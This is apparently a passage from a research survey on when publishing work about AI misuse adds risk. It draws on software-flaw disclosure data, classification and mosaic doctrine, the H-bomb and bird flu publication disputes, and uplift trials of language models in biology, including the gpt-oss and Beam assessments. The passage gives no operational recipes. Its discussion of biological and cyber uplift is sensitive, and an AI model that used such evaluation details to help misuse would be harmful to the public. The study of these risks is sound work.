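| Attackers were already using it at publication | Down 0.85 points, from 1.20% | Down 0.87 points, from 1.42% |
| Exploit code was public within one month | Down 1.53 points, from 2.84% | No clear change |
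| Exploit code was public within three months | No clear change | No clear change |

The share of flaws that attackers use can fall even if the number of attacks does not. If a company discloses 100 flaws and attackers use two of them, the share is 2%. If it then discloses 100 more that attackers ignore, the share falls to 1%, although attackers are as active as before. Something like this seems to have happened, because the number of flaws that attackers used within three months stayed at about 6.5 a month across the Glasswing firms, with no significant change relative to the other large firms.

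Relative to the other large firms, the number of Glasswing flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with disclosures, but the number of flaws that attackers used did not change significantly. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and choose the flaws they expect to bring the best return. If so, more exploit code does not necessarily lead to more attacks.

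The evidence is too thin to settle whether disclosure helps attackers. Much of the fall in the share of attacked flaws involves flaws that attackers were already using at publication, so publication cannot have caused those attacks. The relevant attacks are those that began afterwards, and only five Glasswing flaws from the launch period were first attacked within 90 days after publication. Mosk's estimates rule out a doubling of attacks on the Glasswing firms' products but not a moderate increase, and he calls the fall in the share suggestive rather than established.

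The comparison groups have weaknesses too. Anthropic chose the participants, and Chinese firms publish under different rules. Security firms also detect attacks on Chinese products much later, so in the main period only eight flaws in Chinese products had a known attack within three months, compared with 59 in the Glasswing firms' products. The catalogues record when people learned of an attack, which may be long after it began. Mosk could see when vendors issued patches but not when users installed them.

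### From software flaws to AI research

The most useful lesson for AI researchers is that publishing a description, releasing a working tool and carrying out an attack are separate events. Mosk notes that many flaws with public exploit code are never used in attacks, and that many attacks use unpublished code. A misuse technique that is called "already public" may have been described publicly without a working tool being released. It is also a mistake to assume that releasing a tool will always lead to attacks.

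The Glasswing results are weaker evidence about republishing old ideas than they might seem. Most of the additional flaws were new discoveries, so disclosing them made secret information public. Only the exploit code was a new format for something already public, and Mosk did not compare similar flaws with and without it.

Software flaws also differ from AI misuse in how people can fix them. A vendor can usually patch a flaw, and publication gives users a reason to install the patch. There is no comparable fix for people's tendency to believe a well-written scam letter. A company can correct weaknesses in a chatbot that runs on its own servers more easily than a vendor can fix ordinary software, because users do not have to install anything, but it cannot do the same for models that people have already downloaded.

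A patched flaw also becomes less useful to attackers as users update their software, whereas a general technique for misusing chatbots may work on future models. Someone who uses such a technique to write a convincing letter seldom leaves the kind of dated record that made the software studies possible, so researchers might never notice if a format change increased AI misuse by a fifth.

Attackers in the Glasswing study also lacked access to Mythos Preview. Once attackers have comparable models, Mosk expects the two sides' relative capabilities to decide the outcome. An attacker with such a model could write exploits for many newly published flaws, and the limits on attackers' capacity that seem to have protected users in 2026 might no longer apply.

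### Published techniques as training data

Published techniques may also help people who never read them, because AI developers train models on text from the internet. Patrick Fussell, who leads an IBM team that simulates attacks on clients, argues in *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data* that every public blog post, code repository and conference recording about a technique can become training material. He writes that six years ago, an inexperienced attacker had to study a technique, set up a lab and work through failures, and the delay gave defenders time to respond. He thinks a patient person with a reasonably good model can now do work that once required years of experience.

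Fussell expects researchers to share their most advanced work in private groups, and he says some conference speakers already discuss techniques without releasing the full code. He admits this would make it harder for newcomers to learn and for security teams to build defences from public research. He also sees a benefit in techniques staying effective for longer, which would suit a company that sells simulated attacks.

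Evidence supports part of this argument. Developers train models on public web pages, and models have become much better at cyber tasks. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the UK AI Security Institute's expert-level hacking exercises, and no model could solve any of them a year earlier.

It is much less clear that published attack techniques caused the improvement. According to Mosk, Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically to find and exploit flaws, and the ability emerged from better reasoning about code and greater autonomy. If general skill with code explains most of the improvement, withholding security research would do little to slow it. But security writing may still have contributed, since a model can learn from it without its developer intending that.

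Fussell presents no data on how much unskilled attackers benefit, or on how much weaker a model would be without the published work. Researchers could test the claim by training two otherwise identical models, one with the material and one without it, and measuring how much each helps beginners. The experiment would not settle whether to publish a particular paper, because a single document is a tiny part of a modern training set. Another explanation of a familiar technique probably adds nothing. It is still conjecture that the first clear explanation of an obscure technique might add something.

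A new format may also matter because it makes results easy to check automatically. Mosk explains that AI systems are well suited to finding memory errors because a crash confirms the error, so a model can check its own guesses with almost no effort. A benchmark with automatic scoring could similarly help someone building a harmful tool, who could adjust a model, rerun the test and keep whatever raised the score. A prose description of the same tasks would be less useful for this.

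### The same format can help defenders

The same features that make a format useful to attackers can make it useful to defenders. *Publish Your Threat Models!* (Kohnfelder and Shostack, 2025) argues this for threat models, documents in which a product's designers describe what could go wrong and how they have dealt with it. Many companies keep these documents private. Kohnfelder and Shostack acknowledge that some people will call a published threat model a roadmap for attackers, but they conclude that the benefits far outweigh the dangers.

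Their argument depends on the value of a new format. They say that working out a threat model from a program's code is a major undertaking even when all the code is public, and may be impossible, because the code does not record every decision or operating procedure. Customers who receive the finished threat model can see which threats the designers considered, add protection where it is missing, and avoid paying for protection they already have. If the threat model omits an obvious threat, customers can ask why.

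Some of Kohnfelder and Shostack's examples involve AI or other contentious technology. Meta published a threat model for a system that processes private data with AI. Apple and Google published the risks of their COVID-19 exposure notification system and the measures they had taken against them. According to Kohnfelder and Shostack, many objections to exposure notification were to designs people had imagined, and a public document let critics discuss the real one.

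However, a threat model that saves a customer weeks of analysis may save an intruder weeks as well. Kohnfelder and Shostack have long experience, and one of them helped publish threat models at an earlier company, but they wrote a position paper. They did not systematically survey products or measure whether publication changed the number of attacks.

Kohnfelder and Shostack's case for publishing threat models is strongest for threats that the designers have already dealt with. A customer can check the protection, and an attacker learns mainly that an approach is unlikely to work. The case is weaker for a known weakness that has no fix, since the customer may be able to do little except stop using the product. Kohnfelder and Shostack accept that companies may need to review and redact their internal documents before publishing them. A company that discovers an unfixed weakness while writing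 its threat model can publish the rest and add that entry once it has a fix, much as people who find software flaws give the vendor time to prepare a patch.

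## How have governments, courts and journals treated compilations of public facts?

Officials, judges and journal editors argued about compilations of public facts long before AI researchers did. The US government has a written rule on compilations of its own information, and US courts have accepted similar but looser reasoning. Journal editors have mostly relied on their own judgement.

### The US rule on compilations

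President Barack Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets out how US officials may classify information. Section 1.7(e) lets them classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals an additional association or relationship that qualifies for classification and that the individual items do not reveal. A NASA regulation, *§ 1203.302*, repeats the rule and defines a compilation as an aggregate of pre-existing unclassified items.

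Suppose an army base publishes its canteen orders, parking records and language school timetable. Someone who compares them could notice that one unit has stopped eating at the base, left its cars there and just finished a course in a particular language, and could then guess where the soldiers have gone. Officials could classify a document that combined the three lists, because it reveals a deployment that no single list reveals. They could not classify a collection of canteen orders from fifty bases merely because it would save a spy some work. The classification rule is therefore narrower than a test of marginal risk, which would also count the work saved.

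Obama's order also requires officials to be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do, and to leave the information unclassified if there is significant doubt. They may not use classification to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, or classify basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security. Most importantly, the government must own or control the information, or someone must have produced it by or for the government. The order therefore does not cover a private citizen who assembles newspaper cuttings at home, though it may cover a government contractor or grant holder. A contractor or grant holder who believes that their work needs classifying must protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide.

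The order also treats "public" as a matter of degree. The government does not automatically have to declassify information because someone has leaked identical or similar information. To reclassify a properly released document, an official must show, among other things, that the government can reasonably recover it "without bringing undue attention to the information." This requirement addresses an attention hazard, since trying to recover a forgotten document could draw attention to it.

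People who work on classification have doubts about the compilation rule. *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a chapter based on a 1992 article, argues that secrecy has unavoidable drawbacks, so officials should classify only information that warrants protection and that they can keep from an adversary. A compilation is hard to keep from an adversary who can collect the same public items. Some specialists would rather classify the item that gives the secret away, and they see a secret compilation as a sign that somebody forgot to classify that item earlier. This works when one item reveals most of the secret, like the hard piece in the puzzle model, but it would not work for the army base, where all three lists look harmless.

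### The mosaic theory

*Mosaic theory* is the legal version of the aggregation argument. Pozen defines it as the idea that pieces of information with little or no use individually can become significant when someone combines them and sees how they relate.

The argument matters most under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 1* explains that the act's first exemption allows agencies to withhold properly classified information. An agency can therefore refuse to release a compilation it has lawfully classified.

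Courts have also accepted mosaic reasoning about records that nobody had classified as compilations. In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the Supreme Court let the Central Intelligence Agency withhold the names of institutions in a research programme because an observer might use them to identify individual researchers. In 2003 a federal appeals court let the Justice Department withhold the names of people detained after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The court reasoned that even if a terrorist group knew some of its members were in custody, a complete list could help it confirm which ones.

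The main criticism of the mosaic theory is that it can justify withholding almost anything. *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (Pozen, 2005), the first detailed study of the theory, found that agencies used it more aggressively after 2001. Pozen accepts that the theory is essentially valid, but objects that agencies have applied it in ways that nobody could prove wrong and that invite abuse. He argues, against precedent, that judges should examine such claims more closely. Charles Davis, who has studied government secrecy for two decades, similarly complained to Defense Media Network that the theory is ambiguous.

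Such a claim is hard to disprove because a judge has no way of knowing what foreign spies already have. If a journalist requests only the canteen orders, the army can reply that a spy may already have the other two lists. It could give the same answer about the parking records, the laundry bills or the number of light bulbs.

In *The Mosaic Theory*, Jaffer (2010) considers the theory uncontroversial as a description of the world, but distinguishes that description from its usual use as an argument. An argument for secrecy needs some reason to think that the particular facts at issue would complete a harmful picture, not just the truism that facts can be combined.

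Officials who classify a compilation can justify their decision more easily than officials who withhold a single piece of information, because they have the whole compilation and can explain what it reveals, at least to a judge in private. Similarly, a reviewer who objects to a survey of AI research can point to the connection it makes. If a reviewer objects to one harmless table because somebody might combine it with something else, the researchers have good reason to ask what that something else is.

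Mosaic reasoning does not always favour secrecy. Just Security, a website on law and national security, notes that Justices Alito and Sotomayor supported a version of it in opinions about surveillance. They considered how long the monitoring lasted and how much information it gathered, because a long record of someone's movements can reveal far more than any single observation.

### The hydrogen bomb article

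In February 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer, finished "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It," an article for *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine. He wanted ordinary citizens to be able to form their own opinions about nuclear weapons. His editor, Erwin Knoll, thought the article would also show that government secrecy did not work.

According to the judge's opinion, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), the magazine sent the article to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical details. Officials replied that much of the article was secret. They offered to help rewrite those passages so that the rest could appear, but the magazine said it would publish unless a court stopped it. The government then sued.

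The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which defines "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, and some related nuclear subjects, unless the government has declassified it. The definition applies no matter who produced the data. Lawyers call such information *born secret* because it is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never seen a government document. A rule limited to the government's own information, like the one in Obama's order, would not have covered an article that Morland had researched himself.

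Morland and the magazine argued that the article contained only data that was already public and that any diligent person could find. They said other countries already had it or could get it. The government disputed this, but also argued that whether the data was public should not decide the case. In its view, the court had to compare the practical effect of the earlier disclosures with that of the new article. It claimed a right to censor material taken entirely from public sources if drawing it together threatened immediate, direct and irreparable harm.

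Warren sided with the government, partly because he found that the article contained vital concepts missing from public sources. The physicist Hans Bethe had said in a sworn statement that the public literature did not reveal the design described in the article. The case is therefore a poor test of whether a court would suppress a compilation of entirely public facts.

Warren also found that Morland had added something to the public facts, which were scattered across many sources and suggested several possible designs. No public source correctly described the type that the United States used. Morland needed enough expertise to recognise which information was relevant and to ask the right questions. To show how long people can miss a basic idea, Warren described an oversight by French physicists in the 1930s that seems elementary in hindsight, but that no nuclear physicist noticed for about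 a year.

Warren did not think the article would let anyone build a bomb in a basement, since a country would also need a large industry and a team of talented scientists. He worried that it could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and finish sooner. The defendants said other countries would get the bomb eventually anyway. Warren answered that time can matter, and gave the example of German rockets that arrived too late to have much effect on the Second World War.

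Some of Warren's evidence was weaker. Only five countries had hydrogen bombs some 26 years after the first American one, so he doubted that the information was easy to obtain. But he had just explained that a bomb requires a large industry, so a lack of factories may have held other countries back more than a lack of information.

Warren ultimately based his decision on what he called a "disparity of risk." Wrongly stopping the magazine from publishing would seriously damage press freedom, but a later court could correct that mistake, whereas wrongly allowing publication could lead to nuclear war. He also saw no reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

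The difference in stakes is a good reason for caution, but a judge cannot decide a case on that basis without some estimate of how likely the harm is. Otherwise, a judge could ban any publication for which someone can imagine a catastrophic use. Warren's own estimates varied. He found that publication "could" materially reduce the time some countries needed, but also that it "will" cause direct and immediate damage by speeding them up.

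Before ruling, Warren offered to appoint five mediators: two weapons scientists, two people from the media, and a lawyer or retired judge as chair. They would have had ten days to negotiate specific deletions. The parties did not agree, and he issued the injunction.

The government's attempt to suppress the article also helped to verify it. The court ruled that the public literature lacked a correct description and that Morland's account was more accurate than anything in print, so anyone who read the opinion could tell that the article was worth finding. The magazine had asked the government to confirm the technical details, and the government came close to doing so publicly through the lawsuit.

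The injunction did not last. Other newspapers published the secret information and the government gave up, according to *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*, an entry in Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia of free speech law. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October 1979 in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, and *The Progressive* printed the article in November. So no higher court decided whether Warren was right about compilations or whether the born-secret rule is constitutional.

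### The poisoned milk paper

The Federation of American Scientists, which had urged the two sides in the *Progressive* case to settle, warned the court that genetic engineering might one day raise the same problem. In 2003 a group of editors and scientists acknowledged in *Uncensored exchange of scientific results* (Journal Editors and Authors Group, 2003) that journals should not publish some information. In 2005 one of the journals that had promised to give such papers special review had to decide whether to publish a paper on terrorism.

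Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford University built a mathematical model of a terrorist attack on the US milk supply to estimate how many people would fall ill under different conditions. McCook reports in *PNAS publishes bioterror paper, after all* that their paper also identified where the dairy industry was most vulnerable and which measures could prevent an attack.

The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) planned to publish the paper on 25 May 2005. The scenario was about to become widely known, because Wein also described it that month in an essay for The New York Times. Officials at the US Department of Health and Human Services asked the journal to wait, arguing that the paper was a blueprint for terrorists. PNAS delayed the paper until 28 June, then published it without substantive changes.

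Bruce Alberts, president of the academy that publishes the journal, explained the decision in an editorial, *Modeling attacks on the food supply* (Alberts, 2005). He reasoned that a terrorist could find the critical information with a simple Google search, and that publication could help the country protect itself. Check (2005) reports in *Bioterror paper gets online* that the department's assistant secretary, Stewart Simonson, respected the decision but disagreed with it. Nobody had asked a court to stop publication, so the decision was the journal's to make.

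Finding facts with a search engine doesn't show that an analysis of them is also available. Wein and Liu added calculations of how the facts fitted together and which weaknesses mattered most. If the dairy industry learned something new from the paper, an attacker may have learned it too. Alberts could consistently hold that the paper helped defenders but not attackers only if the new analysis was useful mainly to defenders. A comparison of protective measures might meet that condition, but it is harder to argue that a list of weak points does.

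Wein's best argument, which he made to Check, was that published weaknesses let the public put pressure on policymakers who delay. He said that neither the food industry nor the government had made any perceptible move towards protecting food against deliberate attack. The argument works even if the paper helped attackers a little, because the benefit could still outweigh the added risk, but it depends on somebody responding to the pressure. The debate at least continued, and a year later the National Academies' *Bioterrorism and the Food Supply* (2006) collected three papers on the same scenario.

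Elisa Harris, a security analyst at the University of Maryland, drew a different lesson from the dispute. She told Check that the 2003 statement was not enough and that journals and scientists needed real guidelines for judging manuscripts. A new government committee, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, was about to hold its first meeting, and Alberts suggested that it study the milk paper.

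### The bird flu papers

Six years later, in a harder case, the same board had to judge the paper by Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam on the modified bird flu virus described earlier, and a related paper by Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The mutations in Fouchier's virus were already known from nature, so his paper's contribution was their combination and evidence of what it did.

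In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. But laboratories that monitor bird flu needed those details, and there was no established system for sharing them only with those laboratories. Experts at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 concluded that such a system could not be set up quickly, and favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

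The board met again in March to consider revised versions. It unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper and voted 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. Its members had received more information about the risks and benefits, and the majority no longer thought the papers would immediately enable misuse. They also gave weight to the free sharing of information between countries, because pandemic preparation depends on it. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

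When the board changed its recommendation, it had new information and revised manuscripts, and partial release had turned out to be harder than it looked. The change therefore doesn't show that the first recommendation was foolish. Six members still voted against Fouchier's paper, so experts who had read the same material disagreed about its risk.

The Dutch government also maintained that Fouchier needed a licence under European Union rules to send his manuscript to an American journal, because doing so was an export of sensitive technology. He applied under protest and received the licence in April 2012, but his institution went to court to establish that he had never needed one.

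The European rules exempted basic scientific research and information already in the public domain. In September 2013 a Dutch district court held that neither exemption covered the manuscript. An appeals court in Amsterdam annulled that judgment in July 2015 on procedural grounds, without settling whether researchers need a licence to submit such papers.

The public-domain exemption raises a problem for any researcher who combines known material, because the resulting manuscript is not public until someone publishes it. If officials consider only whether the manuscript is public, its authors may need permission to publish it, even though publication would make it exempt. Officials who consider only whether the source material is public will miss a new combination, which was the contribution in dispute.

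### How far the cases apply to AI research

AI researchers cannot rely on these cases to show that a result is safe because its parts are public. The government's lawyers in 1979, the drafters of the classification rule and the biosecurity board all held that a combination could be more sensitive than its parts. Even Alberts relied on the stronger claim that a terrorist could easily find the critical information, not just that it existed somewhere.

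The cases also don't give reviewers a reason to object to every compilation. The classification rule is a useful model because it requires officials to identify the relationship that a compilation reveals. A reviewer of an AI survey can be asked to do the same in a private note to the researchers. The note should also identify any labour that the survey saves, which the rule doesn't cover. If the reviewer can identify neither a relationship nor saved labour, the objection has the weakness that Pozen found in the mosaic theory.

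The legal powers in these cases would reach only some AI work. Obama's order covers a project that a laboratory carries out for the government, but not an independent team that tests chatbots with its own money. The Atomic Energy Act can apply to privately funded work too, but only on nuclear subjects. Its definition of Restricted Data does not depend on the author, so it could plausibly cover nuclear weapon designs that a chatbot wrote during a safety test. The *Progressive* case ended before a higher court could rule on how far the definition extends. Present export rules are a separate matter.

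The milk case is the closest comparison for most AI papers, since the people who produced and published the work made the final decision. But in that case, officials could telephone an editor at PNAS before it published the paper. AI researchers often post their papers online before any journal or conference has reviewed them, so any pause has to come from the researchers or their employer before the first upload.

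Delaying publication is also more useful if somebody uses the time. The delay to the bird flu papers gave the board time to examine better evidence, while the milk paper was essentially the same after its four-week delay. An AI company that receives a paper in advance might use the time to fix its chatbot, but a month's delay may achieve very little for a model that people have already downloaded.

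The largest gap is in the evidence about risk. Warren relied on sworn statements from experts who contradicted one another, Alberts on what an internet search could find, and the biosecurity board on its members' judgement. None of them had an experiment that compared what people could do using the disputed work with what they could do using public sources alone. Such an experiment would have been too dangerous with a hydrogen bomb, but AI researchers can run safer versions for many kinds of misuse.

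## How is the added risk of a single release measured?

The judges, editors and advisers in those older disputes had no test for what a publication added, so they had to estimate it. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues proposed a more orderly method with six steps, adapted from threat modelling in computer security. They designed it for AI models that anyone can download, but it also works for papers and datasets, as an invented, low-stakes case shows.

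A newspaper prints a weekly prize crossword. It receives 400 correct entries, draws one at random and calls the sender, who must explain three of the answers to win. If the sender fails, nobody gets the prize that week. A programmer wants to release a free program that solves crosswords and explains each answer. The programmer points out that websites already publish the solutions.

| Step | Question | The crossword program |
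|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who might misuse the release, how, and with what resources? | Readers with a computer and no special skill, who enter answers they did not work out |
| 2. Existing risk | How much of this happens already? | 100 of the 400 correct entries come from people who copied the answers |
| 3. Existing defences | What limits it now? | The telephone call, which half of the cheats fail |
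| 4. Evidence of added risk | What would the release change? | 20 more people cheat, and nine in ten cheats can now explain the answers |
| 5. Ease of defence | How easily could people adapt? | The editor could make the sender solve a new clue during the call |
| 6. Uncertainty and assumptions | What could make the estimate wrong? | More readers may hear of the program than expected, or a faster version may solve the new clue in time |

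Before the release, the chance that a cheat wins in a given week is 100/400 × 0.5, or 12.5%. Afterwards it is 120/420 × 0.9, or about 26%. The programmer was right that the answers were already public, but the 20 extra cheats alone would have raised the chance only to about 14%. The rest of the increase comes from the explanations, which help cheats pass the telephone call.

The fifth step lowers the chance of a cheat winning to 2.9% if only one cheat in ten can solve a new clue during the call. With the new clue but no program, the chance would be 2.5%, so the program still adds some risk, but very little.

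Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to two kinds of misuse. They judged that downloadable models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. They reached the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images of real people. Such images existed long before AI, but someone could adapt a downloadable model to depict a particular person, and people without expertise could then use it. Both kinds of misuse predated the models, so knowing that a harm already existed was not enough to judge how much risk the models added.

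The assessment of software flaws is now out of date. It relied on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access than attackers to the best tools and that improving models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Models have since become much better at finding and exploiting flaws, so someone would have to repeat the analysis. The sixth step makes this easier by recording which assumptions to check.

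Kapoor and colleagues say that the method also cannot weigh added risk against the benefits of a release, and that it covers only risks somebody has already thought of. Six of the seven earlier studies they checked left some of the steps incomplete. This did not make those studies wrong, but it meant that they could not show an increase in risk by themselves.

### Testing the claim that "it is already public"

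The most direct evidence for the fourth step comes from an uplift trial. Researchers randomly divide volunteers into two groups and give everyone the same task. One group can use the internet, and the other can also use an AI model.

Both groups can reach all the public material, so access to it cannot explain a difference in their results. If the group with the model does better, the model must have helped people find the material, understand it, combine it or spot mistakes in it. If people could already use the material without that help, the two groups should do about equally well. Researchers could test a draft paper the same way before publishing it, by giving one group the internet and the other the internet plus the draft.

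The result depends on what the control group can use. A trial that compares two AI models shows which one helps more, but it doesn't show whether either helps more than a web search. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as the main name for such studies because the word doesn't specify a study's design, exactly what it estimates, or the direction of the effect.

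A trial also doesn't measure how many people a release would attract, because the researchers assign the task to everyone. In the crossword example, a trial could show that nine in ten cheats can explain the answers, but not that 20 more readers would start cheating.

Early trials mostly asked people to find information or write plans. In 2024, studies by the research organisation RAND and by OpenAI found that language models did not significantly increase access to the information needed for a biological attack beyond what the internet already provided. The studies did not show whether people could carry out what they had read.

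### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of physical laboratory work with 153 participants who had little or no laboratory experience. The trial ran for eight weeks between June and August 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions.

An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The companies' safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous requests, were off. The researchers blocked AI tools for the internet group, including the AI summaries in search engines. Participants received safety training and a list of goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed. The people who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

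The five tasks together modelled the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

Other measures favoured the AI group slightly. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, against 55.3% without it, although chance could plausibly explain the gap. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

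The participants' experience helps explain why AI made so little difference to the final result. In the DNA assembly task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show a hand movement that is hard to describe.

Because so few people completed the core tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks, in an analysis they chose after the trial. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success in a typical task by about 1.4. If the assumptions of their statistical model are right, there is a 95% probability that the true figure is between 0.74, which would mean AI reduces the chance of success by about a quarter, and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval).

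### What a result like this can show

A finding of "no significant difference" does not show that there is no difference. On the main measure, the AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. (The interval for the combined tasks also ends at 2.62, but it comes from a separate calculation.) If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, the interval covers success rates with AI from about 1.6% to 17%. If two more people in the AI group had finished, its rate would have been 7.8%, and AI would have appeared to help.

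Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, but far fewer did. They calculated that, at the success rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The trial is still good evidence against the strongest fears about these models. Of the 77 beginners with access to AI, 73 did not complete the core tasks, so access did not turn most of them into competent laboratory workers. A fivefold increase in success also looks unlikely. But the results are consistent both with a model that adds nothing and with one that nearly doubles the number of people who succeed, and an increase that large could matter if many people try.

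The result also doesn't show that the internet already provided everything the AI models did. Of the 76 people without AI, 71 also failed. In the earlier puzzle model, supplying the easy pieces achieves little if the hard one is missing. If the hard piece in the laboratory was manual skill, an AI model could have supplied every missing fact and still barely changed how many people finished. The results for the smaller steps fit this explanation.

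The trial therefore suggests that information alone, from either source, was not enough for these beginners. It does not show that models merely repeat public information. The result is also a reason to think the risk was low, but that reason would not apply to someone who already had the manual skills.

### Other trials

Results are very different when the whole task is done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* tested 57 beginners, who had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. With AI, their odds of answering correctly were 4.16 times as high as with the internet alone (interval 2.63 to 6.87), and accuracy rose from about 5% to more than 17%. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes from this study and the laboratory trial that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work.

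The two trials differ in more than their tasks, so their results are hard to compare directly. In the computer study, ten participants alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed rather than random order. A few also found some of the test questions online.

The design of a trial can hide part of what AI adds. In that study, the researchers gave all the participants the key published paper for a long virology task. They acknowledge that this probably narrowed the gap between the groups, because nobody had to find the paper. A control group given a well-chosen reading list poorly represents people who have to search the public internet themselves, and a developer could make a model look less risky by providing such a list.

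*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists several other trials with people. Two laboratory studies from 2025 had only eight and ten participants. Another trial found that people scored 2.53 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times as high with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers who ran the computer study say that Anthropic's own trials with beginners contributed to its decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards.

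Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), released with Beam, the company's first downloadable model, describes a newer trial. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to write a plan for a hazardous laboratory project. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, which was already available to download. An expert scored the plans, and nobody carried them out.

The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3. But 17 of the 20 participants scored zero, and one Kimi user scored 56. Without that person, the Kimi average would have been about 1.1. Reflection AI accepts that the difference is not statistically significant and concludes only that neither model gives beginners material uplift.

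Even that conclusion goes further than the design allows. The trial had no group that used only the internet, so it cannot measure uplift over public material. Seventeen scores of zero are evidence only that neither model was enough for most beginners in five hours.

### How OpenAI assessed gpt-oss

Most developers compare models with one another, which is quicker than running trials with people. Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers compared the model with three downloadable rivals and with OpenAI's own closed model o3. They tested the version they planned to release and, because anyone who downloads a model can retrain it, versions they had made as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

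*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports the following results for the retrained versions.

| Test | Compared with downloadable models | Compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | About the same as Kimi K2 | One point better |
| Errors in laboratory protocols | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 | Worse |
| Long answers about biological threats | No clear difference from any of the three | Worse |
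| Problems in protocols that are not online | Clearly better | Worse |
| Four outside biology tests, on average | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing | About the same |
| Hacking exercises | Not compared | Worse |

OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, which a model reaches in biology if it can give beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not significantly advance what the best models could do. They say the findings contributed to the decision to release it.

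This was a careful comparison by the standards of 2025, but two of its choices could bias the result in opposite directions. The researchers did not retrain the rival models, so they probably underestimated what a determined person could already get from them, which would make gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was. But they also used a version of o3 that did not refuse dangerous requests. If the public version's safeguards are harder to evade than the researchers assumed, the public had less help available than the comparison suggests, and gpt-oss added more.

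The fourth test in the table fits least well with a claim that the capability was already available. Experts wrote its questions about procedures they had used themselves and that nobody could find online. Both the original gpt-oss and the retrained version scored significantly higher than the competing downloadable models, but they fell short of human experts at finding problems in protocols.

Reflection AI made a similar comparison for Beam, using 12 downloadable models. Beam came first on a test of knowledge about dangerous pathogens, but its score of 61% was only one point higher than the fifth-placed model's. It came eighth on two broader biology tests and eleventh on two tests of completing tasks with software tools. Reflection AI judged that Beam did not add materially to biological risk. The scores support the claim that Beam was no great advance on the other models, but they don't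 measure how much those models add to what people can do with the internet.

OpenAI's researchers acknowledge that they judged marginal risk by test scores alone. A model that is cheaper to run or easier to retrain could add risk without scoring higher. They also say developers should consider the absolute level of risk, since comparisons with recent models can miss gradual increases.

### Why the evidence is thin

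The most informative experiments would often be illegal or unethical, such as asking volunteers to defraud strangers or build a biological weapon. Researchers use harmless substitutes instead, and must argue that success at the substitute predicts success at the real task. The laboratory trial split the work into separate tasks, simplified some of them and supplied the equipment, so it didn't test whether anyone could set up a laboratory and complete a whole project.

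Written tests resemble real misuse even less. Reflection AI used a chemistry test whose creators left out information they considered too sensitive to publish, and the main virology test it used excludes explicitly hazardous material. If a new model's advantage lies in the excluded material, these tests will not detect it.

Officials can classify work done for the government, so outsiders may not see some of the evidence. They cannot tell whether any secret results agree with the published ones, so the published trials may be misleading.

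Publishing the measurement can itself be hazardous, because a detailed scoring guide for a dangerous plan shows readers what a good plan contains. For the Beam trial, experts prepared a guide with 14 scored items and left out several important ones so that the guide would not become an information hazard. This was sensible, but it meant the scores could not reflect any difference between the two models on the omitted parts. Hong and colleagues had an advisory board assess the risks of publication before they released their results.

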